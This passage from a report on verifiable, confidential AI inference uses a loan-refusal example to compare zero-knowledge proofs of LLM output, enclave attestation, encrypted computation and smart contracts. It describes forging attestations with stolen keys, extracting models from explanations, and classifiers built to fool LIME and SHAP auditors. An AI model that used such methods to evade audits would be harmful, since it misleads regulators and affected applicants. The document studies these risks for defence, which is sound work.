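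*FlashProve-Next* argues that a provider who keeps serving the floating-point model faces worse problems. Its outputs will sometimes differ from those of the version used for proofs, and an honest provider will then have no proof to give. Whether a proof exists also depends on values that should stay hidden, so someone who sends enough requests can learn something about those values from the failures.

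Its own solution is to leave the floating-point model as it is, record the run, and prove randomly chosen pieces of it to within a rounding tolerance. This gives a looser guarantee. Under the default settings, a provider can skip just under half of the computation, or substitute just under half of the tokens in a reply, and always pass. Lowering both limits to a tenth raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the computation needed for proving by about 6.6.

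Those defaults suit a customer who suspects that the provider has swapped in a cheaper model, but not a loan applicant, for whom a single word of the output may be all that matters. *FlashProve-Next* explicitly does not guarantee that small changes to the output will be caught. The design is also at an early stage. It comes from one independent researcher's preprint, and its main demonstration, on a model of 0.6 billion parameters, took 450 seconds of GPU time.

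### What a proof costs

A credit model with a few dozen factors is tiny compared with the models in this research. The computing overhead below matters if the bank uses a language model to read the applicant's file.

Llama 4 Maverick appears to be the largest language model whose output anyone has publicly proved. It has about 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve proves the model's output on one H100, a data-centre GPU. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports timings for an older system,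 zkLLM from 2024, on a model with 7 billion parameters.

| System | Model | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 s for one inference | 183 kB | 2.4 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens; 398 s for 16,384 | 135 MiB (4,096 tokens) | 19 s |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (400B) | About 110 tokens per second | 18.8 MB (1,024 tokens) | 17 s |

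The prover takes about 39 minutes to commit to the weights before FlashProve can prove anything. The provider has to make a new commitment after roughly 16 million requests.

Even small models can be slow to prove. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured proving times of about 104 seconds for GPT-2 Small and 526 seconds for GPT-2 Large with only 16 tokens of text, though on a CPU rather than a GPU.

FlashProve needs about 72 times as much GPU time to produce a proof as vLLM, a common program for running language models, needs to process the same text. At the heaviest load tested, the ratio was 94. Solberg reports a ratio of 41 to 50 for Sable, but the baseline there is Sable's own serving engine, which is 2.7 times slower than a standard one at reading large batches of prompts. A Sable proof of a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents. A bank could easily afford this for each loan refusal, but a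 chatbot company with millions of requests a day might not be able to.

These results are recent and have already made some other papers out of date. In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) still described proofs for models with tens of billions of parameters as computationally prohibitive. In August, a start-up called Attestable announced its own prover. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, it handles up to 16,000 tokens. Infobae reports a speed of 53 to 77 tokens per second, but outsiders cannot confirm this because Attestable has not released its code.

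FlashProve's guarantee also has gaps. It handles at most 1,024 tokens, which might cover a short loan file but not a set of bank statements. It hides the model's weights but not its architecture, and Infobae notes that proving time could leak information about the weights. Solberg, describing a rival system, adds that a reply cut short passes as a complete shorter reply. Anthropic's team used Lean, a program for checking mathematical arguments, to verify that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. But Help Net Security reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match, so users still rely on people to read the code.

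Giving up some secrecy makes proofs much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI* also proposes a protocol in which the prover commits to every intermediate value in 5.8 milliseconds, then opens only the values along one path through the network. Checking takes about 12 milliseconds. The proof has to include the weights along that path, and checking one path does not verify the computation in the rest of the network.

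### How an enclave earns its keys

An enclave avoids most of this overhead because the chip runs the model almost normally. When the enclave starts, the processor computes a hash, called the measurement, of the code and configuration it has loaded. To check the enclave, an outsider sends it a random number. The processor returns a report containing the measurement and that number, signed with a key that the chip maker has certified.

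According to Bicakci, the outsider must check that the signature traces back to the manufacturer, that the measurement matches one on a list the outsider trusts, and that the random number is the one it just sent. Without the last check, the operator could replay an old report. If everything matches, the outsider releases its secrets. The scoring company sends the enclave the key to its encrypted weights, and the bank encrypts the applicant's file so that only the enclave can open it. The cloud company that owns the machine can't read the weights or the file.

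The measurement covers only what the processor loaded at the start. If the program later fetches its weights from a disk, the report does not show which weights it fetched unless the program checks them. The measurement is also just a string of characters, and the applicant can learn nothing from it until somebody she trusts has read the source code, compiled it and obtained the same string. As Bicakci stresses, attestation shows that the approved model processed the unmodified input, but not whether the model decided well.

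Estimates of how much enclave mode slows GPUs vary with the hardware and how well it is configured. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that it reduced the throughput of H100 GPUs by 4–8%. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that waiting times rose by about 21% for a small model and 27–30% for a larger one. On the newer B200 GPUs, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured throughput losses of 1–3% after careful configuration and 30–40% with standard software. They work for Confidential.ai, which appears to sell this technology, so the low figure is probably a best case.

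The delay comes mainly from moving data. *EnclaveX* (2026) explains that everything entering or leaving the GPU must be copied an extra time between protected and unprotected memory. With long inputs and large batches, the GPU spends more of its time calculating, so the copying matters less. Even the largest of these slowdowns is trivial compared with that of generating a proof, which is why companies that want secrecy at scale use enclaves.

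### Private Cloud Compute

Apple's Private Cloud Compute is the best-known service of this kind. Apple devices run small language models themselves and send harder requests to Apple's servers. In its June 2024 security description, Apple set the goal that its staff should be unable to read those requests, even while fixing a fault.

The servers use Apple's own chips. Before a phone sends anything, it checks an attestation from each server it might use and encrypts the request with those servers' keys. The request travels through another company's relay, which hides the phone's internet address. Apple therefore cannot easily steer one person's requests to a server it has tampered with. The server decrypts the request, computes the answer, returns it and deletes the data. Administrators cannot log in remotely, the server has no general-purpose logging, and only a fixed set of approved measurements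 can leave the machine.

To make these promises checkable, Apple keeps a public log of the measurements of every software image it runs on the servers. It can add entries to the log but cannot change or remove them without detection. Phones send data only to servers whose software is in the log. Apple also promised to publish the images themselves within 90 days of logging them. Since October 2024, researchers have been able to run the images in a virtual environment on a Mac, and Apple offers up to $1 million for the most serious flaws. Apple has released source code for only some components, so researchers have to study the rest as compiled programs.

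Apple could still write a version that spies on users, but the log would force it to leave public evidence of it, which researchers might find only after the software had been running for weeks. This guarantee is weaker than a proof, but a company with a reputation to protect has good reason to take it seriously.

Other companies offer comparable services. Bicakci describes one from Microsoft Azure, which publishes a policy specifying the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt (the model's standing instructions). Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* announced research on similar tools, intended to protect its model weights and its users' data.

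All these services protect the person or firm that sends the request. An iPhone user sends her own request. In the loan example, the bank sends the applicant's file, so an enclave would hide the file from the cloud company but not from the bank.

### Physical attacks on enclaves

In autumn 2025, three academic teams showed that someone with physical access to a server can defeat the enclaves most of the industry relies on.

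Researchers at KU Leuven and the universities of Birmingham and Durham published Battering RAM, an attack that uses a device costing about $50 to bypass the memory protection in Intel's SGX enclaves and undermine attestation on AMD's SEV-SNP. Around the same time, a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue announced WireTap, an attack that extracts the secret key an Intel server uses to sign its attestations. They showed that an attacker could use this key against several blockchain networks that use SGX, for example to read confidential transactions.

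Both attacks worked on servers with an older type of memory. In late October, TEE.fail, by some of the WireTap researchers and their colleagues, extended the results to current servers with Intel's TDX and AMD's latest protections. The equipment cost less than $1,000. With the stolen keys, the researchers could forge an attestation that passed the normal checks. They could also make a model appear to be running in one of Nvidia's protected GPUs when it was running without protection.

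The researchers told Intel and AMD about the findings months before publishing. Neither company disputed them, but both replied that their products are not meant to withstand physical attacks of this type, and AMD said it did not plan to issue a fix.

This position is defensible for a customer who rents machines from a large cloud company, because the customer mainly fears remote hackers and curious administrators, and the cloud company guards its buildings. But if the bank runs the enclave in its own data centre, the party the loan applicant wants protection from has physical access to the machine, and she could not tell a forged attestation from a real one. She would be safer if the bank rented the hardware from a company with no interest in her application, but she cannot normally learn from the attestation who has physical access to the machine.

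Apple tries to reduce the same risk by photographing the components of each server before sealing it and having an outside observer monitor the checks when it reaches the data centre. Relying on those procedures means trusting Apple and the observer.

### Computing on hidden data

With homomorphic encryption, the bank could encrypt a file and the scoring company could compute the score from it without seeing the file's contents or showing the bank the weights. Only the bank could read the result.

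Secure multi-party computation gets a similar result by splitting the data. Suppose the bank wants to multiply an income figure of 42 by a weight of 3, using two servers and numbers that wrap round at 1,000. The bank sends server A a random number, 700, and sends server B 342, since 700 + 342 wraps round to 42. Each share by itself is a random number, so it doesn't reveal the income. Server A multiplies its share by 3 and gets 100 after wrapping, and server B gets 26. The bank adds these to get 126, the right answer.

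Suppose that server B secretly subtracts 50 from its result. The bank receives 76 and cannot detect the change. Homomorphic encryption has the same weakness, because a server can run a smaller or stricter model on the encrypted file and return a well-formed encrypted answer. In both cases the applicant's data stays secret, but the score is wrong.

A system can add checks to catch this. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) argues that secrecy makes checking easier. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* describes Priveri, a multi-party system from Pal and colleagues in which the client hides test inputs with known answers at random positions among the real ones. The servers cannot read the inputs, so they cannot cheat on the real ones while behaving correctly on the tests. *Show Me You Comply* gives a running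 time of 22.1 seconds on a 7-billion-parameter model, much less than a full proof takes. However, the guarantee is only statistical, and it assumes that the servers do not collude. In the example above, two servers that compared their shares would learn the income.

Neither technique is ready for large models without such shortcuts. Bicakci estimates that homomorphic encryption is several orders of magnitude too slow for language models and expects similar problems with multi-party computation. The same paper's estimate for zero-knowledge proofs was out of date within seven months, so this estimate may also become outdated.

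### Public re-execution

A smart contract gets its integrity from many computers repeating the same calculation. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a blockchain as a machine with a current state *s*, which includes all balances and stored data. When someone submits a transaction *t*, a fixed rule *δ* gives the next state, *s′ = δ(s, t)*. On a public chain such as Ethereum, each node that checks the ledger applies the rule itself and rejects a new entry whose result differs from its own.

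If the bank put the toy credit model on such a chain, every node would multiply 43 by 80, add 29 times 53, get 4,977 and record a refusal. A bank employee who wanted a different answer would have to get most of the network's nodes to accept it. The nodes can agree only if they all get exactly the same result, so contracts need whole-number arithmetic, as circuits do. Every node must also see the applicant's data and the weights.

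No public network could have every node run a large language model, so developers run the model elsewhere and have the contract check evidence about the result. Xia and colleagues list the options as a cryptographic proof, a hardware attestation, a fraud proof or no evidence at all. With fraud proofs, a result stands unless someone proves an error during a set challenge period, so at least one honest party has to check it. A contract that accepts an attestation can be no more reliable than the chip that signed it, which is why the WireTap attack affected blockchains.

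Some contracts also let whoever holds a particular key replace the code. The nodes will run whatever the holder installs, so an applicant should ask who has that key before relying on the contract.

### Who can see and who can alter

In the table, "alter" means changing the run without detection. Each row describes one method in its usual form, used alone for the loan decision.

| Method | Who can see the input | Who can see the model | Who can see the steps | Who can see the output | Who can alter the run | What she must still trust |
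|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | Whoever runs the model; the verifier only if told | Whoever runs it | Whoever runs it | Whoever runs it, and the verifier | Nobody, except with negligible probability | The cryptography, the proof software, the link between commitment and official model, and the data in her file |
| Enclave | The bank, which sends it, but not the machine's operator | The scoring company | Nobody outside the enclave, barring leaks | The bank | Somebody with physical access and the right equipment | The chip maker, the firmware, the people who reviewed the code, and the security of the building |
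| Homomorphic encryption | The bank, which holds the key | The scoring company | Nobody in readable form | The bank | The scoring company | The scoring company's honesty about which model it ran |
| Multi-party computation | The bank; no single server | The scoring company; no single server if it splits the weights too | No single server | The bank | Any server, unless the protocol adds checks | That the servers do not collude, and that any checks work |
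| Public smart contract | Everyone | Everyone | Everyone | Everyone | A majority of the network, or the holder of an upgrade key, though publicly | The code, the network and whoever supplied her data |

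## Where do the two sets of demands conflict?

People raise four objections to combining explainable decisions with trustless computation. A proof that a model ran does not give the reason for its decision. An explanation can reveal the model or the data that the system is meant to hide. A system that keeps no records cannot show later how it reached a decision. Nobody can correct a program that cannot be altered.

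A tiny credit model is enough to test all of them. Suppose the scoring company's formula is

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt + 1

with income and debt in units of $10,000, and the bank lends to anyone who scores at least 1. The applicant has an income of 4 and a debt of 3, so she scores 8 − 9 + 1 = 0 and the bank refuses her. The company has published a commitment to the numbers 2, −3 and 1, but keeps the numbers themselves secret.

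### A proof of execution is not a reason

The bank sends the applicant her score with a valid proof that the model it had committed to produced the score from her file. She still does not know whether her income or her debt lowered her score, or how much either would have to change to raise it by a point. The proof would be equally valid if the secret formula deducted points for her postcode.

A counterfactual explanation tells her more. If she cut her debt by a third of a unit, or about $3,334, she would score 8 − 8 + 1 = 1 and get the loan. She now knows that she could reduce her debt, and that she should check the bank's record of it. If she really owes 2 units and the record is wrong, her correct score is 3 and she has good grounds for an appeal.

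This works only if the explanation describes the model used to refuse her. Leonelli (2026) objects in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that post-hoc explanations have no formal connection to the reasoning behind an output, so a person who disputes a LIME explanation is disputing an approximation built by a different system. The toy model avoids this problem because the counterfactual follows from the formula by arithmetic. With a large model, the applicant could hold a proof about the model and an explanation of only an approximation to it. Leonelli would instead do the reasoning in a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables joined by explicit probabilities, so that an affected person can point to the step she disagrees with. The applicant could then contest the reasoning itself, but she would have to see it, and the scoring company wants to keep it secret.

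Nothing about the proof stops the bank from adding a reason. The difficulty is what the reason gives away.

### How an explanation gives away a model

The gradient of a model lists how fast its output changes as each input rises. Here it is (2, −3), because each extra unit of income adds 2 points and each extra unit of debt subtracts 3. A bank might well send this to an applicant, because it shows her how everything in her file counts. But these numbers are also the model's weights. She knows her own file and score, so she can solve 0 = 2 × 4 − 3 × 3 + *c* to get the remaining parameter, *c* = 1, and a single honest explanation is therefore enough for her to recover the whole model.

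Cryptography cannot prevent this disclosure. A zero-knowledge proof that the gradient is (2, −3) reveals nothing beyond the gradient, but the company wanted to hide the gradient itself.

In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) pointed out the problem and extended it to neural networks with one hidden layer. Each of the *h* units in that layer is off on one side of a boundary in the input space and on at the other. Between boundaries, the network is linear, so its gradient is constant. The attacker picks a random line through the input space and uses binary search to find a point where the gradient jumps. The change in the gradient gives the weights of one unit, except for their sign, which a later step recovers. If the units' weight vectors are linearly independent, the attacker needs a number of gradients proportional to *h* log *h*. With ordinary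 predictions instead of gradients, the number of queries would also grow with the number of input features.

Counterfactuals leak information in a different way, because each one marks a point on the boundary between approval and refusal. In the toy model, this boundary is the line 2 × income = 3 × debt. How much the applicant learns depends on how the bank measures the "smallest" change. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) shows this for linear models in general.

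If the bank uses straight-line distance, the nearest approved file has an income of about 4.15 and a debt of about 2.77. The shortest path to a line meets it at a right angle, so the change of +0.15 and −0.23 is in the same proportion as the weights, 2 to −3. With that proportion and one point on the boundary, the applicant can draw the whole boundary and predict the bank's decision on anyone, even without knowing the scale of the scores.

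If the bank instead adds up the changes to each feature and minimises the total, it can always find an answer that changes only one feature, such as debt down by a third. This gives her one point on the boundary, which isn't enough to determine the whole line. For a model with *p* features, Otto and colleagues show that *p* + 1 well-chosen counterfactuals are normally enough to recover the boundary. Their results assume that the bank always returns an exact nearest counterfactual and that every feature can take any value, but real credit files contain categories and facts that nobody can change, such as age.

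Otto and colleagues note that banks often use linear models because financial rules favour interpretable models. The models that are easiest to explain are therefore among the easiest to copy.

### Copying larger models

For more complex models, the attacker usually trains a copy on the answers it collects. In *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) tested this on small neural networks that predicted income, reoffending and credit card default. Their attacker submitted a file, received the decision and a counterfactual, and used both as training examples. They measured success mainly by fidelity, the share of new cases in which the copy and the original give the same decision.

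The table compares attacks that use explanations with attacks that use only predictions. The last row comes from a study by Miura and colleagues, as reported in *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of 25 studies of attacks that use explanations.

| Study | Model copied | With explanations | With predictions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues | Handwritten digits | 95% accuracy after 10 gradients | 95% accuracy after 1,000 predictions |
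| Aïvodji and colleagues | Credit card default | 97% fidelity after 100 counterfactuals | 88.5% fidelity after 4,948 predictions |
| Aïvodji and colleagues | Income above $50,000 | 94–95% fidelity after 1,000 counterfactuals | 81% fidelity after 8,059 predictions |
| Miura and colleagues | Small photographs | 81% accuracy after 2.5 million gradients | 81% accuracy after 20 million predictions |

The credit card result is the closest to the loan case. Counterfactuals help the attacker so much there because they lie near the boundary, where a copy is most likely to be wrong, and because they provide equal numbers of approvals and refusals. Knowing what real files look like mattered more than knowing the original network's design, which made little difference. When the attacker had to invent files at random, fidelity after 1,000 queries on the income data fell to 84–86%.

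A single refused applicant cannot do this, because she has one file and receives one letter. The realistic attacker is a competitor who can submit hundreds of files, or a group of applicants who pool their letters. A bank that checks each applicant's identity has some protection that an open website lacks. But Aïvodji and colleagues doubt that monitoring will catch the attack, because an attacker can spread a few hundred normal-looking queries over several accounts.

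Withholding explanations doesn't make the model safe either. If the bank reveals scores, an attacker could submit three invented files with (income, debt) of (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and work out all three parameters from the scores of 1, 3 and −2. A fair measure of an explanation's harm is therefore how much more the attacker learns with it than without it, all else being equal. Oksuz and colleagues complain that many studies also change the attack method, which can make explanations look more dangerous than they are.

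### What explanations reveal about people

Explanations can also leak personal data, which matters more to most applicants than the scoring company's secrets.

In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to learn whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Models are often more certain about people they trained on, so those people tend to be further from the decision boundary, and a counterfactual reveals that distance. Oksuz and colleagues cite results from a study by Pawelczyk and colleagues. The most successful attack they cite, on home-equity credit data, identified 5.13% of the people in the training set while wrongly flagging 1% of the people outside it. Random guessing would have identified 1% of the training set. On other datasets the attack did little better than chance. This is a modest risk for a credit model, though the attacker may be highly confident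 about the few people it exposes.

Some explanations reveal the personal data of the people who receive them. Shapley values, a common type of feature attribution, assign each feature a share of the difference between a person's score and the average score. Suppose the average applicant has an income of 5 and a debt of 2, and so scores 5. Our applicant's income of 4 contributes 2 × (4 − 5) = −2 and her debt of 3 contributes −3 × (3 − 2) = −3, which takes her score from 5 to 0. Anyone who sees these contributions and knows the weights and averages can calculate her income and debt.

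Attackers do not need to know the weights in advance. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack by Luo and colleagues on commercial services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. The attacker sent its own files to the services, learned how the attributions related to the inputs, and then reconstructed another customer's inputs from that customer's report. The attack can work even if the victim's data was not used for training, so protecting the training data does not prevent it.

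Duddu and Boutet, also covered in the review, inferred people's race or sex from a model's explanations. This worked even when the model had never received that information, because other features correlated with it.

A bank might use an enclave to hide an applicant's file from its cloud company, then defeat that purpose by storing the detailed explanation of its decision in an ordinary database that the same company runs. Oksuz and colleagues recommend treating such explanations as sensitive data, with encryption, limited access and a deadline for deletion. These measures do not make the explanation less accurate, but they do not stop a recipient from using it to copy the model.

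### The price of a vaguer explanation

To protect the model, the bank can make its explanations less detailed or add noise to them. It could tell the applicant only that her debt was the main problem, as lenders in the United States often do. This reveals little about the weights, but she can't tell whether she needs to repay $3,000 or $30,000.

Noise can make an explanation false. If the bank randomly shifted its counterfactual and told her to cut her debt by a quarter of a unit, she would score 8 − 8.25 + 1 = 0.75, and the bank would refuse her again. Such an explanation would also be hard to reconcile with the European requirement to describe the procedure that the controller actually applied to her data.

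The bank could avoid misleading her by adding a margin to the change it recommends. If it told her to cut her debt by two thirds of a unit, she would still get the loan despite small errors in her file, but she would have to repay twice as much as necessary. Otto and colleagues find that such "robust" counterfactuals give a linear model some protection, because an attacker who knows the margin also has to learn the original decision on each file. This protects the bank's model little in lending, since anyone who receives the explanation already knows that the bank refused the loan.

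The experimental results on noise are mixed:

- Milli and colleagues averaged gradients over many slightly altered inputs, a common way to make explanations of images clearer. It made practically no difference to the attack.
- Yan and colleagues perturbed the explanations themselves, which according to Oksuz and colleagues changed the accuracy of the stolen copy by only 0.49 to 0.65 percentage points.
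- A system called DeepLeak clipped, masked and added noise to explanations. Oksuz and colleagues report that it reduced membership leakage by 46.5–95% and made the explanations at most 3.3% less useful on average, but its developers evaluated it only against membership attacks.
- Ezzeddine and colleagues generated counterfactuals with differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise to limit how much the result depends on any one record. In the review's account, copying became almost as hard as it would be without counterfactuals, and the explanations kept some of their usefulness.

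A defence against one kind of leak may not prevent another. Training the model with differential privacy protects the people in the training data, but it does not stop anyone from copying the model or inferring what is in an applicant's file from her explanation. It can also move the decision boundary and make the model less accurate.

Researchers disagree about whether this trade-off is unavoidable. Aïvodji and colleagues expect attacks to improve as explanations become more realistic. Oksuz and colleagues reject this as a general rule, because leakage depends on whether an explanation contains the specific information an attack needs, and people may not need that information. Their position fits the evidence better. A counterfactual that changes one feature is more useful to the applicant than one that changes every feature by an odd amount, and it reveals less of the boundary. But some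 leakage is inevitable, since even "cut your debt by a third" reveals something true about a secret formula. If enough people receive such statements, somebody can combine them to learn more about the formula.

### Decisions that leave no record

Services such as Apple's Private Cloud Compute protect people by deleting their requests after answering them. If the bank scored loan applications this way, neither its staff nor a hacker could later read the applicant's file. But suppose the applicant learns six months later that her debt was 2 when the bank refused her. To check the decision, somebody needs the file the model received, the version of the model, and the pass mark at the time. Once the file is deleted, nobody can tell whether the bank had the wrong figure.

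The AI Act's logging duties, once they apply, will not fully solve this problem, because they do not require logs detailed enough to reconstruct a single refusal. A fuller record would create another problem, because the GDPR requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than necessary.

The bank could keep evidence about the file without keeping the file. Bicakci, writing about AI systems that help public agencies assess grant proposals, suggests a signed and timestamped bundle for each proposal. The bundle contains a hash of the original document, a hash of the cleaned-up version that the model read, the measurement of the model and scoring rules, and the result. A tamper-evident log stores this evidence, so an appeals body can detect whether the agency used the wrong rules, or whether anyone altered the proposal before scoring or changed the score afterwards.

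A hash can confirm a file only if somebody still has the file. A grant applicant usually keeps a copy of her proposal, but a loan applicant may never have seen the data that a credit agency sent to the bank. Anyone who obtains the hash of a short file can also guess its contents by hashing every possibility. If income and debt were whole numbers from 0 to 99, there would be only 10,000 combinations to try. The bank would need to mix a long random number into the hash and give the applicant both that number and a copy of her file.

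A sealed log would keep the file but restrict who can open it. The enclave could encrypt each applicant's record with a separate key and split the key into shares for the bank, the regulator and an ombudsperson, so that no single share reveals anything. If an applicant appealed, the holders would combine their shares and open only her record. After the appeal deadline, they would destroy the shares, and nobody could read the record again.

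This would let an appeals body reconstruct the decision while keeping the file from the bank's ordinary staff and the cloud company. But access would depend on people. The three holders could agree to open a record without good cause, a court could order them to open it, or one of them could lose its share. Requiring only two of the three shares would protect against a loss but make collusion easier. Somebody would also have to check that the enclave logged every decision, including any the bank would rather leave out.

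Private Cloud Compute is designed to leave nothing for anyone to read, whereas the sealed log leaves an encrypted copy that certain people can open together. This would be a real loss of privacy for someone asking a phone assistant a private question, but it seems a reasonable exchange for a loan refusal, because the bank already has the applicant's file and the applicant may need the record more than anyone else does.

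### Code that nobody can correct

Suppose the bank puts the toy model in a smart contract that approves or refuses loans automatically. The contract receives a debt figure of 3 for the applicant, calculates a 0 and refuses her. She then proves that her debt was 2, and a court orders the bank to reverse the decision. If the contract has no function for correcting a past result and nobody can change its code, the bank cannot carry out the order within the contract.

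The two sets of demands conflict when a program's output takes effect automatically and its designers have removed every way for people to intervene. European law gives the affected person the right to have a person step in, which such a system would not allow. A proof or an enclave does not cause the conflict by itself, since a bank that only proves an applicant's score of 0 can still decide to lend to her.

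### Does any of this amount to a deep conflict?

Some work on verifiable AI suggests that the conflict is less serious. Explanations concern what a decision means and why the model reached it, while proofs concern whether a computation took place as claimed, so an explanation and a proof cannot contradict each other. Bicakci takes a similar position, presenting attestation as a supplement to bias analysis, model audits and human review. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* likewise treats a zero-knowledge proof as evidence for an auditor, who then judges legal compliance.

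On this view, proofs can make explanations more valuable. *Show Me You Comply* cites the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which software behaved differently in tests than on the road. A bank could similarly explain a lenient model to regulators and use a harsher one on applicants. A proof tied to a single published commitment would expose the switch, which an explanation alone could not do.

A proof is not a reason, but on this argument that is no obstacle, because the bank can supply the reason separately. The only danger is that the bank, or a court, accepts the proof as a substitute for the reason.

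The argument does much less to address leakage, which comes from the promise to keep the model or data secret and would exist even without proofs. *Show Me You Comply* starts from a conflict between the transparency that regulators want and the confidentiality that companies need. The severity of this conflict depends on how much is disclosed. Giving each refused applicant a single well-chosen counterfactual reveals little about the scoring company's model, while a public service that returns exact gradients to anyone who asks could reveal enough to copy it.

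The two sets of demands still partly conflict over records. Systems that prove or attest to their work tend to produce more evidence than ordinary software, so the demand for integrity supports record-keeping. But a promise to delete everything is incompatible with reconstructing a decision later, unless the applicant has her own copy of what the model received. A sealed log would allow reconstruction, but keeping one means promising less than full deletion.

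Distinguishing meaning from execution does not solve the problem of unalterable code. The applicant in the smart-contract case may understand exactly why the program refused her, have proof that it ran correctly, and have shown that it used the wrong debt, but she still needs somebody who can change the result.

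## Can an explanation be proved correct while the model stays secret?

When a bank explains a refusal, it writes a document that the applicant might later use against it. While the model is secret, she cannot check that the explanation describes the model the bank used to refuse her, or that the bank calculated the explanation honestly. Cryptography can solve part of this problem. An explanation method is a program, so the bank can prove that it ran the program correctly, much as it proves that it computed a score correctly.

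### Many explanations fit one refusal

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings from adversarial ones. A developer debugging her own model wants the most informative explanation. A bank refusing a loan applicant knows that she may be looking for evidence of discrimination, so it prefers an explanation she cannot dispute. The bank might be honest with a long-term customer, who would eventually stop trusting it if its explanations were false, but a refused applicant may never deal with that bank again.

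The bank can choose among different explanations without lying. Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, and that each explanation method describes a different property of the model. LIME describes how the output changes when the person's data change slightly. SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values, compares the person with a reference population. When the researchers applied four methods to one person's result from an income-prediction model, SHAP attributed a large share of the result to the first feature, while a method based on counterfactuals rated the ninth feature as the most important. On German Credit, a standard dataset with 20 features, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person.

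The bank can also influence its explanations by choosing among models that predict equally well. On a diabetes dataset, two types of model agreed on 94% of predictions, yet their SHAP explanations could differ even for a patient who got the same prediction from both. On German Credit, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another. Explanations also depend on the reference population. In a toy example with two groups of people, comparing a person with her own group instead of with everyone moved almost all of the attribution from one feature to the other.

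Bordt and colleagues conclude that an outside examiner should ignore the bank's explanations. Even checking that an explanation matches the model requires running the model on test files, and an examiner who can do that may as well test the model for discrimination directly. This is good advice for a regulator, but a lone applicant cannot run hundreds of test files through a secret model, so she has to rely on whatever the bank sends her.

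### Swapped models and innocent explanations

Secrecy lets the bank swap models as well as choose a convenient method. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to do this: a model owner can make decisions with one model and calculate explanations from another, switch models for particular people, or replace the model after an audit. An applicant could try to catch this by looking for inconsistencies across many decisions and explanations, but she has only her own.

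Commitments are the usual defence, and according to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), they work even for a client who can only send requests and read the answers.

But a bank can produce misleading explanations without swapping anything. LIME and SHAP run the model on artificially altered files, many of which look unlike any real applicant's. A dishonest bank could build a model that discriminates by postcode on realistic files and follows a harmless rule on unrealistic ones. Real applicants would face the discriminatory rule, but the explanation would mostly reflect the harmless one.

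In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers of this kind on several real datasets, including COMPAS, which contains records of criminal defendants. Some of the classifiers were extremely racist by design, but LIME and SHAP still produced innocuous explanations for them. According to *SHLIME* (2025), such a model must behave identically to the biased model on real data and look unbiased to customers and regulators who examine it with these tools.

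A commitment exposes a bank that swaps models, but a bank can still commit to a model that is deceptive from the start.

### How LIME builds an explanation

Yadav and colleagues chose LIME for their system because it explains one decision at a time and works with any type of model. Write *f* for the model and *x* for the applicant's file. LIME then takes five steps:

1. It creates *n* artificial neighbours *z₁, …, zₙ* by making small random changes to *x*.
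2. It gives each neighbour a weight *πᵢ* = exp(−*d*(*x*, *zᵢ*)² / *σ*²), where *d* is the straight-line distance, so that close neighbours count for more. The bandwidth *σ* sets how quickly the weight falls off.
3. It runs the model on every neighbour to get *f*(*zᵢ*).
4. It looks for the linear formula, with coefficients *w*, that best imitates the model on these neighbours.
5. It reports the *K* features with the largest coefficients, ignoring their signs when ranking them.

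In the fourth step, LIME chooses *w* to minimise

Σᵢ *πᵢ* (*f*(*zᵢ*) − *w*·*zᵢ*)² + ‖*w*‖₁

The sum measures how far the linear formula's outputs are from the model's. The last term penalizes the total size of the coefficients, which pushes unimportant ones to zero and keeps the explanation short. Statisticians call this type of fit a LASSO.

If the bank applied LIME to the score in the toy credit model, where score = 2 × income − 3 × debt + 1, LIME's coefficients would be close to 2 and −3. A real model is not a straight-line formula, so the coefficients describe it only near one applicant's file.

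The result depends on *n*, *σ*, *K* and the random neighbours. If a bank could choose these separately for each applicant, it could keep trying new values until the applicant's postcode dropped off the list.

### How ExpProof proves the explanation

ExpProof is a protocol for proving a LIME explanation in zero knowledge. Before any applicant arrives, the bank publishes a commitment to the model's weights and another to a secret random number. The model's architecture is public, and so are the LIME settings, unless the bank commits to them instead.

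When an applicant asks for an explanation, she sends a random number of her own. The bank returns the decision, the explanation and one proof that covers both. The proof must establish four things.

**The neighbours are random.** The bank adds its number to the applicant's and uses the sum as the key to a hash function called Poseidon, which generates the neighbours. The bank fixed its number before it saw hers, and she does not know the bank's number, so neither can steer the result. The proof shows that the neighbours came from the hash function.

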